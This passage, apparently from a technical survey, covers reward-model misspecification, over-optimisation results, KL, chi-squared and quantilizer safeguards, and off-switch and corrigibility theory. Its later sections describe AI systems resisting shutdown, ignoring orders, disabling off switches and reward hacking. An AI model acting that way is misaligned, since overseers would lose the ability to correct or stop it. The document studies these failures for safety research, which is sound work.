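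For a fixed set of possible answers, a low enough root-mean-square error s under the starting policy guarantees low regret. If every answer has a starting probability of at least m, no single error can exceed s/√m, so regret is at most 2s/√m by the bound for uniform errors. With m = 0.001, keeping regret below 0.1 requires an s of about 0.0016. But no positive value of s is low enough for every starting policy. If the reward model overrates a garbled answer by 1.1, that answer has a starting probability of 1 in 1.2 million, and the model is otherwise perfect, then s is only 0.001, but full optimisation still produces only that answer.

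Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that no method can avoid the factor of √C in the worst case. They define coverage by an average rather than a maximum: how many times more likely the policy one would like to match is to give each of its answers than the starting policy is, averaged over those answers. If this average may be as large as C, for any method there are true and learned rewards for which the method falls short of the policy one would like to match by at least ¼ × √C × s. With s = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the shortfall is at least 0.79.

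A few answers can exceed the limit C without ruining the guarantee. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) separates these answers from the rest and assumes that no error is larger than B. If the new policy gives such answers with total probability κ, they add at most B × κ to the average error. With B = 5 and κ = 1%, they add at most 0.05.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

Over-optimisation is the fall in true reward under strong optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurements of it in language models. Because human labels are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these. They then optimised a policy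 against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, this formula fitted the gain in gold score:

gain = d × (a − b × d)

The gain, d(a − bd), is largest when d = a/(2b). Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so developers could optimise against them further before the score fell. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(a − b log d).

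More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

Errors in the learned reward don't have to make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues consider a learned reward equal to the true reward plus independent noise, where both are normally distributed. A fixed share of any gain in learned reward is then real:

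variance of the true reward / (variance of the true reward + variance of the noise)

If the noise has a quarter of the true reward's variance, 80% of any gain in learned reward is a gain in true reward, however hard the system optimises. A fall in true reward must therefore come from a different kind of error. Gao and colleagues attribute such falls mostly to answers unlike those in the training data, for which the learned reward stops tracking the true one.

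DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-like methods when GPT-4-judged win rates replace the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that errors among the highest-scoring answers may do little harm while the policy stays near its starting point, but make the win rate collapse as KL divergence from that point grows. The garbled answers have the same effect. Such errors may barely show up on a test set, because few of its answers score highly.

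Some modified reward models are less prone to over-optimisation than standard ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three models with n up to 405, and the standard Bradley-Terry model produced the highest learned scores but the lowest gold scores. *APLOT* (2025) reports a reward model whose gold score kept rising throughout the limited range of KL divergence tested, though it might still fall under stronger optimisation.

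#### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move when developers have M comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of answers are relevant to any given prompt. They prove that a policy with a KL divergence of at most K from the starting policy can gain at most

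σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

They also construct data sets and policies that come within a constant factor of this limit. They advise letting K grow in proportion to log(pM), because a smaller K wastes some of the information in the comparisons and a larger K risks over-optimisation.

The limit implies steeply diminishing returns to data. An experiment tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for a curve in √M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the square root belongs in the formula.

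The theory concerns scarce data more than misspecification. To show that the limit is achievable, Aouad and colleagues score each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons. A policy's average learned reward then equals its expected true reward, so optimising harder can't lower the expected true reward. This guarantee doesn't hold for a misspecified reward model, and its best K may be much smaller than we would expect from the number of comparisons.

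#### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, using two learned reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. They matched the reward models so that each agreed with the gold labels 79.8% of the time. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in learned reward had no corresponding gain in gold reward.

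The gold reward levelled off and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, because a run with a weaker penalty lost 0.067 from its peak, while runs with stronger penalties lost at most 0.007. This is weak support, since both results fall within the range of losses in runs with the ordinary penalty, which was 0 to 0.10.

A reward model's average accuracy reveals little about what a policy will do once it optimises that model. Wang and colleagues asked the policies about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Before reinforcement learning, the policies invented details 83% and 95% of the time. After training on the Qwen reward model, they did so 97–100% of the time. After training on the Llama reward model, the rate fell to 17% and 30%, but the policies now also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

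Most of these experiments use another reward model as the ground truth, and the study of DPO-like methods uses GPT-4. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge of their own setup, this ignores any difference between the gold model's labels and what people actually want, so real over-optimisation could be worse than measured.

### Learning by trial

A learner that must try options to find out how good they are may have a good approximation in its hypothesis class. But it still has to find that approximation, and trying options can magnify the approximation's errors.

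Suppose the tea learner tries zero and one spoonful and measures their utilities exactly, as 0 and 2. The line through these points predicts 4 for two spoonfuls, but the true utility is 1. The error of 3 is four times that of the closest line. Trying zero and two spoonfuls is safer, because the line then predicts 0.5 for one spoonful, an error of 1.5, which is twice that of the closest line.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, analyse this for options with d features when some linear score is within e of the true reward everywhere. A fitted line's prediction for any option is a weighted sum of the measured rewards. They show how to choose the options to try so that the sizes of these weights add up to at most √(2d). Errors of e in the measurements can then add up to at most e√(2d). After trying about 4d log log d +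 16 options, the learner can pick one whose reward is within about

2e × (1 + √(2d))

of the best. With d = 1,000 and e = 0.01, this takes about 7,700 trials and limits the loss to 0.91. If the learner already had the good approximation, its loss would be at most 0.02.

Getting much closer can take an impractical number of trials. The central idea comes from *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), and Lattimore and colleagues adapt it to single choices. Suppose one option is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. Each option's features form a vector of length 1, and these vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other. If the learner used the valuable option's features as its weights, it would score that option at 1 and the others close to 0, so a good linear approximation exists whichever option is valuable. But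 the learner finds out almost nothing about the other options by trying a worthless one, so on average it has to try half the options.

The number of nearly perpendicular vectors that can fit in a d-dimensional space grows exponentially with d. With d = 1,000, guaranteeing a loss below 2e can take about 18 trillion trials.

The same happens when a task has many steps. Du and colleagues prove that the number of trials can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the agent knows exactly where each action leads and only the rewards are unknown.

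Researchers disagree about how often real problems are like this. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) points out that the features in the construction are uninformative, even though they permit an accurate approximation. Du and colleagues had already argued that almost any way of computing features leads to a hard case in their construction. But the hard case also needs rewards that match the features in an awkward way. A developer who trains features so that similar options have similar features has some reason to expect better results.

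Learning from a fixed data set avoids this amplification if the only goal is to predict well on average. Lattimore and colleagues note that with n data points the average squared error is of order d/n + e², where d does not multiply e². An app that learns from ratings of its own recommendations can't rely on this result, because it needs to find the best option, which may be unlike the ones it has tried. RLHF with a fixed set of comparisons avoids the losses from trying options during learning, but the factor of √C still applies as soon as the policy changes.

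### Staying close to known behaviour

These bounds are a reason to limit how far a policy can move from behaviour on which the learned reward is reliable. RLHF's KL penalty does this, as does the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at MIRI, an AI safety research institute. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the quantilizer with the example of a machine that is told to win money on the stock market and might cause a crash because its utility function doesn't include crashes.

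A quantilizer ranks the starting policy's options by their learned scores and picks at random from the top fraction q. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so C = 1/q. If the starting policy causes an amount h of some kind of harm in expectation, the quantilizer causes at most h/q in expectation, even if nobody has thought of that harm.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends another penalty, based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. To

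 calculate this divergence, one divides each option's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, averages this ratio over the new policy's choices, and subtracts 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it rises much more slowly when the new policy makes an option far more common.

Applying all of these rules to the chatbot with garbled answers shows how much the choice between them can matter. Here β and λ are the coefficients of the KL and χ² penalties.

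| Rule | Best setting | Average true reward | Stronger optimisation | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 9 | 0.99 | n = 1,000 | 0.37 |
| KL penalty | β = 0.58 | 0.79 | β = 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.5 | 1.00 | q = 0.01 | 0.90 |
| χ² penalty | λ = 0.25 | 0.99 | λ = 0.01 | 0.89 |

The KL penalty does worst because it multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/β). When the penalty is weak enough to remove most of the poor answers, most of the output is garbled. The KL penalty does unusually badly in this example because the garbled answers score three times as high as good ones. If the reward model gave garbled answers a score of 1.2, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 would produce good answers more than 98% of the time.

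#### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues call a learned or hand-written reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs, by their definition, when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy. Best-of-1,000 sampling, which picks the sample with the highest proxy reward out of 1,000, is an example, even with a correlation of 0.98.

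Their theorem measures both gains in standard deviations under the starting policy:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

At the χ² penalty's best setting in the table, the theorem guarantees an average true reward of at least 0.91, and the actual average is 0.99. For best-of-1,000, it guarantees only 0.37, and the chatbot's actual average is also 0.37, so the bound can be almost exact.

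For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues penalize a policy for differing from the starting policy in how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares only the probabilities of actions within each situation. In their simulation of diabetes care, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time chose actions close to the starting policy's, but led to dangerous glucose levels.

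They tested the penalties with a known true reward. The table gives median scores (higher is better), with the traffic and glucose scores in thousands.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
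| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Both penalties prevented the worst failures, and the χ² penalty made the larger difference in glucose control. For the chatbot, χ²'s advantage over KL was small compared with the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on the "true" reward, because that reward was itself a reward model and also failed under enough optimisation.

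#### What staying close costs

Keeping a policy close to the starting policy can limit how much it improves. In the pandemic results, the χ² penalty improved the score from −12.26 to −11.17, but a policy trained on the true reward reached −2.65 by behaving very differently from the starting policy. A quantilizer has the same limitation. If only one in a million of the starting policy's answers is excellent, setting q to 0.01 raises the chance of an excellent answer to at most one in 10,000.

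Someone must also choose the strength of the penalty. The theorem's recommended value depends on the correlation with the true reward, which nobody knows exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the best coefficient for each kind of penalty, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, a KL penalty gave no better gold score than stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

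The guarantee weakens over long tasks if the limit applies separately to each step. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 at each of 20 steps can make a harmful sequence about a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Applying the quantilizer once to whole plans keeps the factor to at most 2, but requires sampling and scoring complete plans. The penalty on situations also avoids this problem, but requires training another network to estimate the divergence.

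Huang and colleagues offer a cautious alternative to best-of-n that needs no retraining. It uses χ² divergence to decide which sampled answers to accept, and its performance doesn't degrade as the number of samples grows. On school mathematics problems, best-of-n eventually became less accurate, but their method did not. It still needs a well-chosen penalty, and it can't beat the lower limit of ¼ × √C × s.

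Developers can also extend the data to cover the policy's new behaviour. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that training a new reward model on fresh comparisons at each of k stages adds a gain proportional to log k, if its coefficients stay the same across stages. Wang and colleagues checked random answers against the gold reward during training and penalised the policy for large discrepancies. Raising the share of answers checked from 2% to 20%, while reducing the penalty to match, increased the win rate by about 4 percentage points. Both approaches require more human judgement, when the policy's answers may have become harder to judge.

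### Fitting for decisions instead of predictions

The other approach changes how the learner fits its model. Maximum likelihood rewards accurate predictions for all the data, including data about options that nobody would choose. A decision-focused learner instead picks the parameters whose recommended option turns out best.

In the sugar example, when only a tenth of the comparisons were between zero and one spoonful, maximum likelihood recommended no sugar, and that recommendation lost 2 units of utility. A decision-focused learner with the same straight lines compares only none and two spoonfuls, because any line recommends one of those amounts. If it has ratings for both, it chooses an upward slope, since two spoonfuls are rated higher. It loses 1 unit, the least that a straight line can lose here, whatever the mix of comparisons.

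This advantage is general but depends on the model being wrong. Elmachtoub and Lam (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove that when the model class contains the truth and there is enough data, the regret of maximum likelihood is less likely to exceed any given amount than that of the decision-focused method. If the utility of sugar really is quadratic, for example, comparisons between bad levels help locate the curve and therefore its peak, and maximum likelihood makes more use of them than a decision-focused fit does.

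*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to models that are wrong by different amounts. Decision-focused fitting reduces both of the largest terms in the regret when the model is misspecified, but maximum likelihood can still do better when the model is nearly right.

*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) adds a method with no model, which picks the decision with the best average result in the data. This method does best and maximum likelihood does worst when misspecification is severe compared with the noise in the data, but the order reverses when misspecification is mild. Because more data reduces the effect of noise, a model that was good enough for a small data set may be the wrong choice for a large one.

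Decision-focused fitting also needs different data, because the learner has to estimate how good each recommended option is, and comparisons alone may not be enough for this when people's preferences differ. Picking the decision with the best past results is impossible for a chatbot, since most of its possible answers have never occurred. The calculation is also harder. When there are only a few options, a small change in the parameters usually leaves the recommendation unchanged, so it doesn't show which way to adjust them.

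Decision-focused fitting also doesn't protect against a change in conditions. The delivery company that didn't record safety learned to prefer slow trips, which were usually safer. A decision-focused fit to the same past trips would also choose the slowest, because that was the best choice based on speed alone. It would do just as badly once slow trips were no longer safer.

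## Why a misspecified learner may stop deferring to people

The delivery company could limit the damage if its manager could veto a bad trip and the system accepted her decision. According to one influential argument, a system that is uncertain about what people want will accept such corrections. The argument can fail when what people actually want is not among the possibilities the system considers.

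### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model the argument with two players, a person and a robot. The robot has an action in mind that is worth U to the person. It wants to maximise her utility, but it has only a probability distribution for U, while she knows the true value. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, which is worth U.
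- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

If the person always makes the better choice, waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. Compared with the better of the other two options, the robot expects to gain

value of waiting = the smaller of (chance that U > 0 × average gain in that case) and (chance that U < 0 × average loss in that case)

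The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps because the person's decision depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. An assistant can book an expensive hotel for a traveller, and it thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. An assistant that puts the value between −10 and 90 still prefers to ask, but only slightly, because asking is worth 40.5 and booking at once is worth 40.

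That narrow margin disappears if the traveller might give a misleading answer. Neth calculates that the second assistant should book without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is the opposite of what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot shouldn't always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

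Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive the exact limit when the person follows the Bradley-Terry rule and the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution. If a higher β means a more reliable person, as in Boltzmann choice, the robot is willing to wait if and only if

size of the average U ≤ β × (variance of U) / 2

They also show that robots that would each wait when alone may not wait in a group, if the value of their combined actions isn't the sum of the individual values. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) find that when the person and the assistant see different things, the assistant sometimes avoids shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational.

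### The value of asking about sugar

After 1,000 comparisons, the tea learner with two hypotheses had log-odds of about 150 in favour of the false hypothesis that each extra spoonful of sugar adds 1 unit of utility.

Suppose an assistant with these beliefs has put one spoonful into a customer's cup and is about to add another. It can add the sugar at once, or propose it and wait for her to say "go on" or "stop". The second spoonful is worth +1 under one hypothesis and −1 under the other, and its true value is −1. If the assistant expects a perfectly reliable answer, then

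value of waiting = P(second spoonful is worth −1) × 1 = 1 / (1 + e^150) ≈ 7 × 10^−66

The customer would say "stop", so the true gain from waiting is 1. The table shows how the assistant's estimate changes as it gets more data, first for a customer who always answers correctly and then for one who follows the Bradley-Terry rule.

| Comparisons so far | Typical log-odds | Computed gain from waiting, perfect answers | Computed gain from waiting, Bradley-Terry answers |
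|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| 100 | 15 | 0.0000003 | −0.27 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 7 × 10^−66 | −0.27 |
| True gain | | 1 | 0.73 |

With perfect answers, the assistant always has some reason to wait. But after 100 comparisons, it will go ahead without asking if answering would take time or attention that the customer values at even a millionth of a unit. With Bradley-Terry answers, the assistant expects waiting to do harm, because it thinks she likes the sugar and will wrongly refuse it 27% of the time.

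An assistant that can consider every slope has the same problem. After 1,000 comparisons, its estimate of the second spoonful's value has a mean of 0.30 and a variance of about 0.004. By Agrawal and colleagues' formula, it will wait for a Bradley-Terry customer with β = 1 only if that mean is at most 0.002. More data would lower this limit but leave the mean unchanged.

Forcing the two-hypothesis assistant to ask wouldn't teach it the truth either. Each answer shifts its log-odds by only 1, sometimes upwards, so they would take about 325 answers to reach zero. After that it would favour the other false hypothesis and choose to serve tea without sugar, which is worse for her than two spoonfuls.

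### Should robots obey orders?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a long series of orders from a person. In each round, the robot either carries out the ordered action or picks another. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features. The person knows the weights but sometimes gives a poor order, and the robot must infer the weights from her orders. Milli and colleagues measure the robot's obedience, which is how often it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, which is how much more reward it earns on average than a robot that always obeys.

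If the robot's model is correct, the best policy never has a negative autonomy advantage, and it has a positive one if the person makes mistakes. In the long run, the robot follows only the orders that are actually best, and its advantage is largest with the people who make the most mistakes. These results are a real argument against blind obedience.

In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, a robot that lacked some of the features the person cared about obeyed less than it would have with the correct model, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model. It still did better than a robot that always obeyed, and its advantage converged to the highest possible level.

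A robot whose model lacks relevant features obeys less often because it follows an order only if some weights in its hypothesis class would make the ordered action the best one. If the model includes only speed, some weights can make the fastest or the slowest of ten trips the best, but none can do so for the eight in between. If a manager orders one of those eight because it is the safest, the robot will treat her order as a mistake.

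#### A test for falling back on obedience

Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. The robot obeys every order for an initial period. For each order, it fits the weights to that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the ordered action. With an adequate hypothesis class, they nearly always should. If the check fails too often, the robot concludes that features are missing and continues to obey. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than an ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when none were missing.

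The test would also detect the tea assistant's misspecification if customers ordered from a menu with all three levels of sugar. They would order one spoonful 67% of the time under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, and no straight line ranks one spoonful above both of the others. But the test would not detect the misspecification if customers only ever chose between two cups, since some line explains any single choice between two cups.

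The test also fails when the robot has a large but incomplete set of features. If the robot measures at least nine features, then, except in special cases, each of ten possible actions is the best under some set of weights. The robot will therefore pass the test no matter how many important features it lacks. Reward models with thousands of features would need a test based on many choices together.

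### A sign error and an order to stop

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs a case in which a robot disregards an order to shut down. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows.

Carey's robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead, so it values the risky option at 2 or 54. The robot does not consider that its formula could be wrong.

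A faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the person orders. It can learn about θ from her orders, but both values of θ favour the risky option. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the result is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative average value whatever the person does.

An off switch with a payoff of 0 doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects a payoff of 2 or 54 from carrying on. The off-switch theorem guarantees a positive incentive to wait only if the robot thinks the action might be harmful, and the action isn't harmful under any of this robot's hypotheses. The robot also allows for a small chance that the person gives a bad order, which is enough to make it ignore her.

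Carey chose the numbers to make the game a losing one, and they don't measure how common or harmful such errors are. But the robot will ignore the order whenever every hypothesis in its class favours continuing, regardless of the size of the loss. Carey adds that an error in the prior would cause the same problem.

Carey also describes an error that Milli and colleagues' test would miss. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always carries out the bad one. When the person orders the good action, the robot records an order for the combined action, which matches its prediction. It therefore passes the test and keeps repeating the bad action indefinitely, so if the good action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

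### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, raised an objection called the problem of fully updated deference, which applies even if the hypothesis class is correct. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as MIRI's response to Russell's research group at Berkeley.

An uncertain assistant defers because it can learn about the person's utility function from her decision. But it can also learn by watching her and asking questions, while keeping the final decision for itself. Once it has learned everything it can, it gains nothing more by deferring. If it foresees this, it may resist shutdown now to act on its conclusions later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

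Neth makes a related distinction between learning what a person says and deferring to her, which means giving up the choice of how to act on it. If the traveller's answer in the second hotel example has a 2% chance of being misleading, the assistant loses nothing by hearing it, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

A learner with a correct class may stop deferring without harming the person. Suppose a tea assistant with the quadratic formula has found the true utilities, and a customer who follows the Bradley-Terry rule chooses between one spoonful and two. If the assistant obeys her, her average utility is 1.73, because she picks two by mistake 27% of the time. If it ignores her choice and always serves one, her utility is 2. The assistant with straight lines also ignores her choice, but serves two. Both assistants are confident and calculate that asking has no value, so people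 can't tell which one is right from its willingness to defer.

Fully updated deference therefore seems most dangerous when the assistant's final conclusion is wrong. Yudkowsky worries that nobody knows how to specify hypotheses and a prior that would lead a very capable system to the right conclusion. The evidence on missing features and wrong choice models supports this concern. Deference may also be desirable when the assistant has the right answer, because people may value making their own decisions. A learner can take this into account only if its hypothesis class includes utility functions that depend on who decides.

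An assistant can remain uncertain about a person's goal even when its hypothesis class is correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that if the person takes an action that is best for two goals, that action can't show the assistant which goal is the true one, even if the person never errs. If no available evidence could separate the two goals, the assistant would learn nothing by deferring and would maximise their average.

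### Keeping some weight on "none of these"

One reply is to have the learner reserve some probability for every hypothesis in its class being false. In standard assistance games, which model an assistant trying to help a person whose goal it doesn't know, the assistant doesn't do this. As *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out, the assistant is uncertain about which utility function the person has, but not about whether a utility function is the right way to represent her values.

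Suppose the tea assistant always keeps a probability q on "none of these" and assumes that the second spoonful would then be worth −1. If the customer answers perfectly, the value of waiting is q, so a q of 1% justifies asking whenever the question itself loses less than 0.01 in value. If she follows the Bradley-Terry rule, waiting gains 0.73 when the sugar is bad for her and loses 0.27 when it is good, so q has to exceed 27% for waiting to be worthwhile. An assistant with that much doubt about everything would ask many unnecessary questions.

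"None of these" also makes no predictions of its own, so designers must decide how much harm to expect if it is true. If they allow for unlimited harm, the assistant might never act without permission. They must also keep the data from driving q down. For example, a catch-all hypothesis that predicts every choice to be 50-50 would eventually lose its probability to the best-fitting straight line.

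Extra uncertainty can make a robot less useful even when it encourages deference. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to defer but made it worse at picking which action to propose, and this loss grew with the number of possible actions.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are fallible, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone. It leaves open whether designers can use what they know about human utility to build priors that favour deferring. Neth doubts that this would be any easier than writing down the right reward function, the difficulty the off-switch game was supposed to avoid.

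### A duty to defer outside the learned objective

Designers could instead make the system obey certain orders whatever it has learned. If the programmers in Carey's game hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe option and then shut the robot down if it takes the risky path anyway. This yields 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

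The override fails if the robot can reach the risky option by a path where the person can't give the order. A faulty robot takes that path because it expects to do better without interference. Rewarding the robot for shutting down is a poor solution, because a large enough reward makes even a working robot shut down, which leaves the person with nothing. Carey also tries setting the shutdown reward equal to what the robot would have expected from continuing. The robot then accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward, but not if doing so would bring even a tiny benefit.

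Carey recommends a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, together with a system that has no incentive to remove it, even if the reward model, prior or list of actions is wrong. This is hard to achieve. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when doing so means giving up something they value.

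*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes scoring an assistant separately on deference, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, avoiding side effects, and the task itself. Deference has a large enough weight to override the task score. The tea assistant's log-odds of 150 then wouldn't matter, because proposing the sugar and waiting would always score higher than adding it.

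This assistant waits for approval whenever it can, so it gives up the autonomy advantage that Milli and colleagues identified. It also relies on an attentive overseer. Nayebi proves that obedience alone doesn't guarantee a good result, but that people benefit on average if shutdown does no harm on average and the overseer rejects every proposal she expects to be worse than shutdown.

The scores for deference and safety may also contain errors. Nayebi's abstract refers to scores learned with a small mean squared error, but the single-round theorem assumes a limit on the largest error in any possible situation. Developers can't check whether the scores meet that limit any more easily than they can for a chatbot's reward model.

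The theorem for several rounds is weaker. It requires safety margins larger than a quantity that grows with the discount factor, which Nayebi's definitions allow only if the discount factor is below one ninth. Each round then matters less than a ninth as much as the one before, far steeper discounting than designers normally use. The bound on the chance of failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra round, so it offers little assurance about long tasks.

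More recent work also tries to separate deference from the accuracy of a learned utility function. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that an agent accepts updates to it, and notes that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that already tries to maximise human utility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI systems will normally have settled rather than uncertain goals. If so, uncertainty will rarely be the reason they defer. The paper presents no proof of this conjecture and acknowledges rival views.

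### Keeping the class broad

Milli and colleagues' results suggest that it is better to give a robot too many features than too few. Adding a squared term would have been enough for the tea assistant to settle on one spoonful. With a broader class, the posterior still narrows, so the assistant will still ask less as it learns, but it is more likely to be right by the time it does.

Adding features means the assistant needs more data to estimate the extra weights, and features added at random won't necessarily include the one that matters. Carey also points out that exact Bayesian reasoning about every possible world and utility function is intractable, so designers have to use approximations, which can introduce their own errors.

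A system that modifies itself could also lose hypotheses that its designers included. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes an agent that discards concepts such as consent or harm because they seem unnecessary for earning reward. The agent would then treat people's corrections about those concepts as noise or isolated exceptions. The paper presents this as a theoretical risk and does not demonstrate it in deployed systems.

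*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that observes both the person's action and the reward in each round. The assistant learns how to respond to her actions, even though her preferences may change over time. Observing rewards could reveal a mistake that the assistant would miss if it relied on its model of her choices, but the tea assistant would need a way to measure how much each customer enjoyed her tea.

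## Noticing that no hypothesis fits, and enlarging the class

The tea assistant can compare the choices it predicts with the choices its customers make. This can show that no straight line describes their preferences, even if the assistant never measures their enjoyment.

### Relative fit and absolute fit

The posterior can't reveal the problem, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other. A goodness-of-fit test instead compares the data with what the best hypothesis would lead us to expect if it were true. Suppose customers make 500 choices between zero and one spoonful and 500 between one and two. The best straight line predicts that they take the sweeter cup about 287 times in each group. They actually take it about 440 times in the first group and 134 times in the second. Pearson's chi-squared statistic squares each gap, divides it by the variance that the model predicts,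 and adds up the results:

153² / 122 + 153² / 122 ≈ 383

If the line were correct, this figure would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. Even with ten choices in each group, the test would reject the line about 83% of the time.

A statistical test that rejects a model doesn't show what is wrong with the model or how much the flaw matters. For example, Tang and colleagues' test rejected the Bradley-Terry model, but the model still predicted Chatbot Arena votes well.

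### Estimating how well any hypothesis explains a person

Bobu and colleagues built a check of absolute fit into a robot that learns from people. The check uses β, which measures how reliably a person picks what she likes best in Boltzmann choice. Most learners fix β in advance, but this robot estimates it together with the weights on its features. When a person demonstrates a task by guiding the arm, the robot treats the movement as a Boltzmann choice among all possible movements. A movement's utility is minus its cost, and the cost is a weighted sum of the movement's features. Doubling the weights and halving β would leave every prediction unchanged, so the robot considers only weight vectors of length 1.

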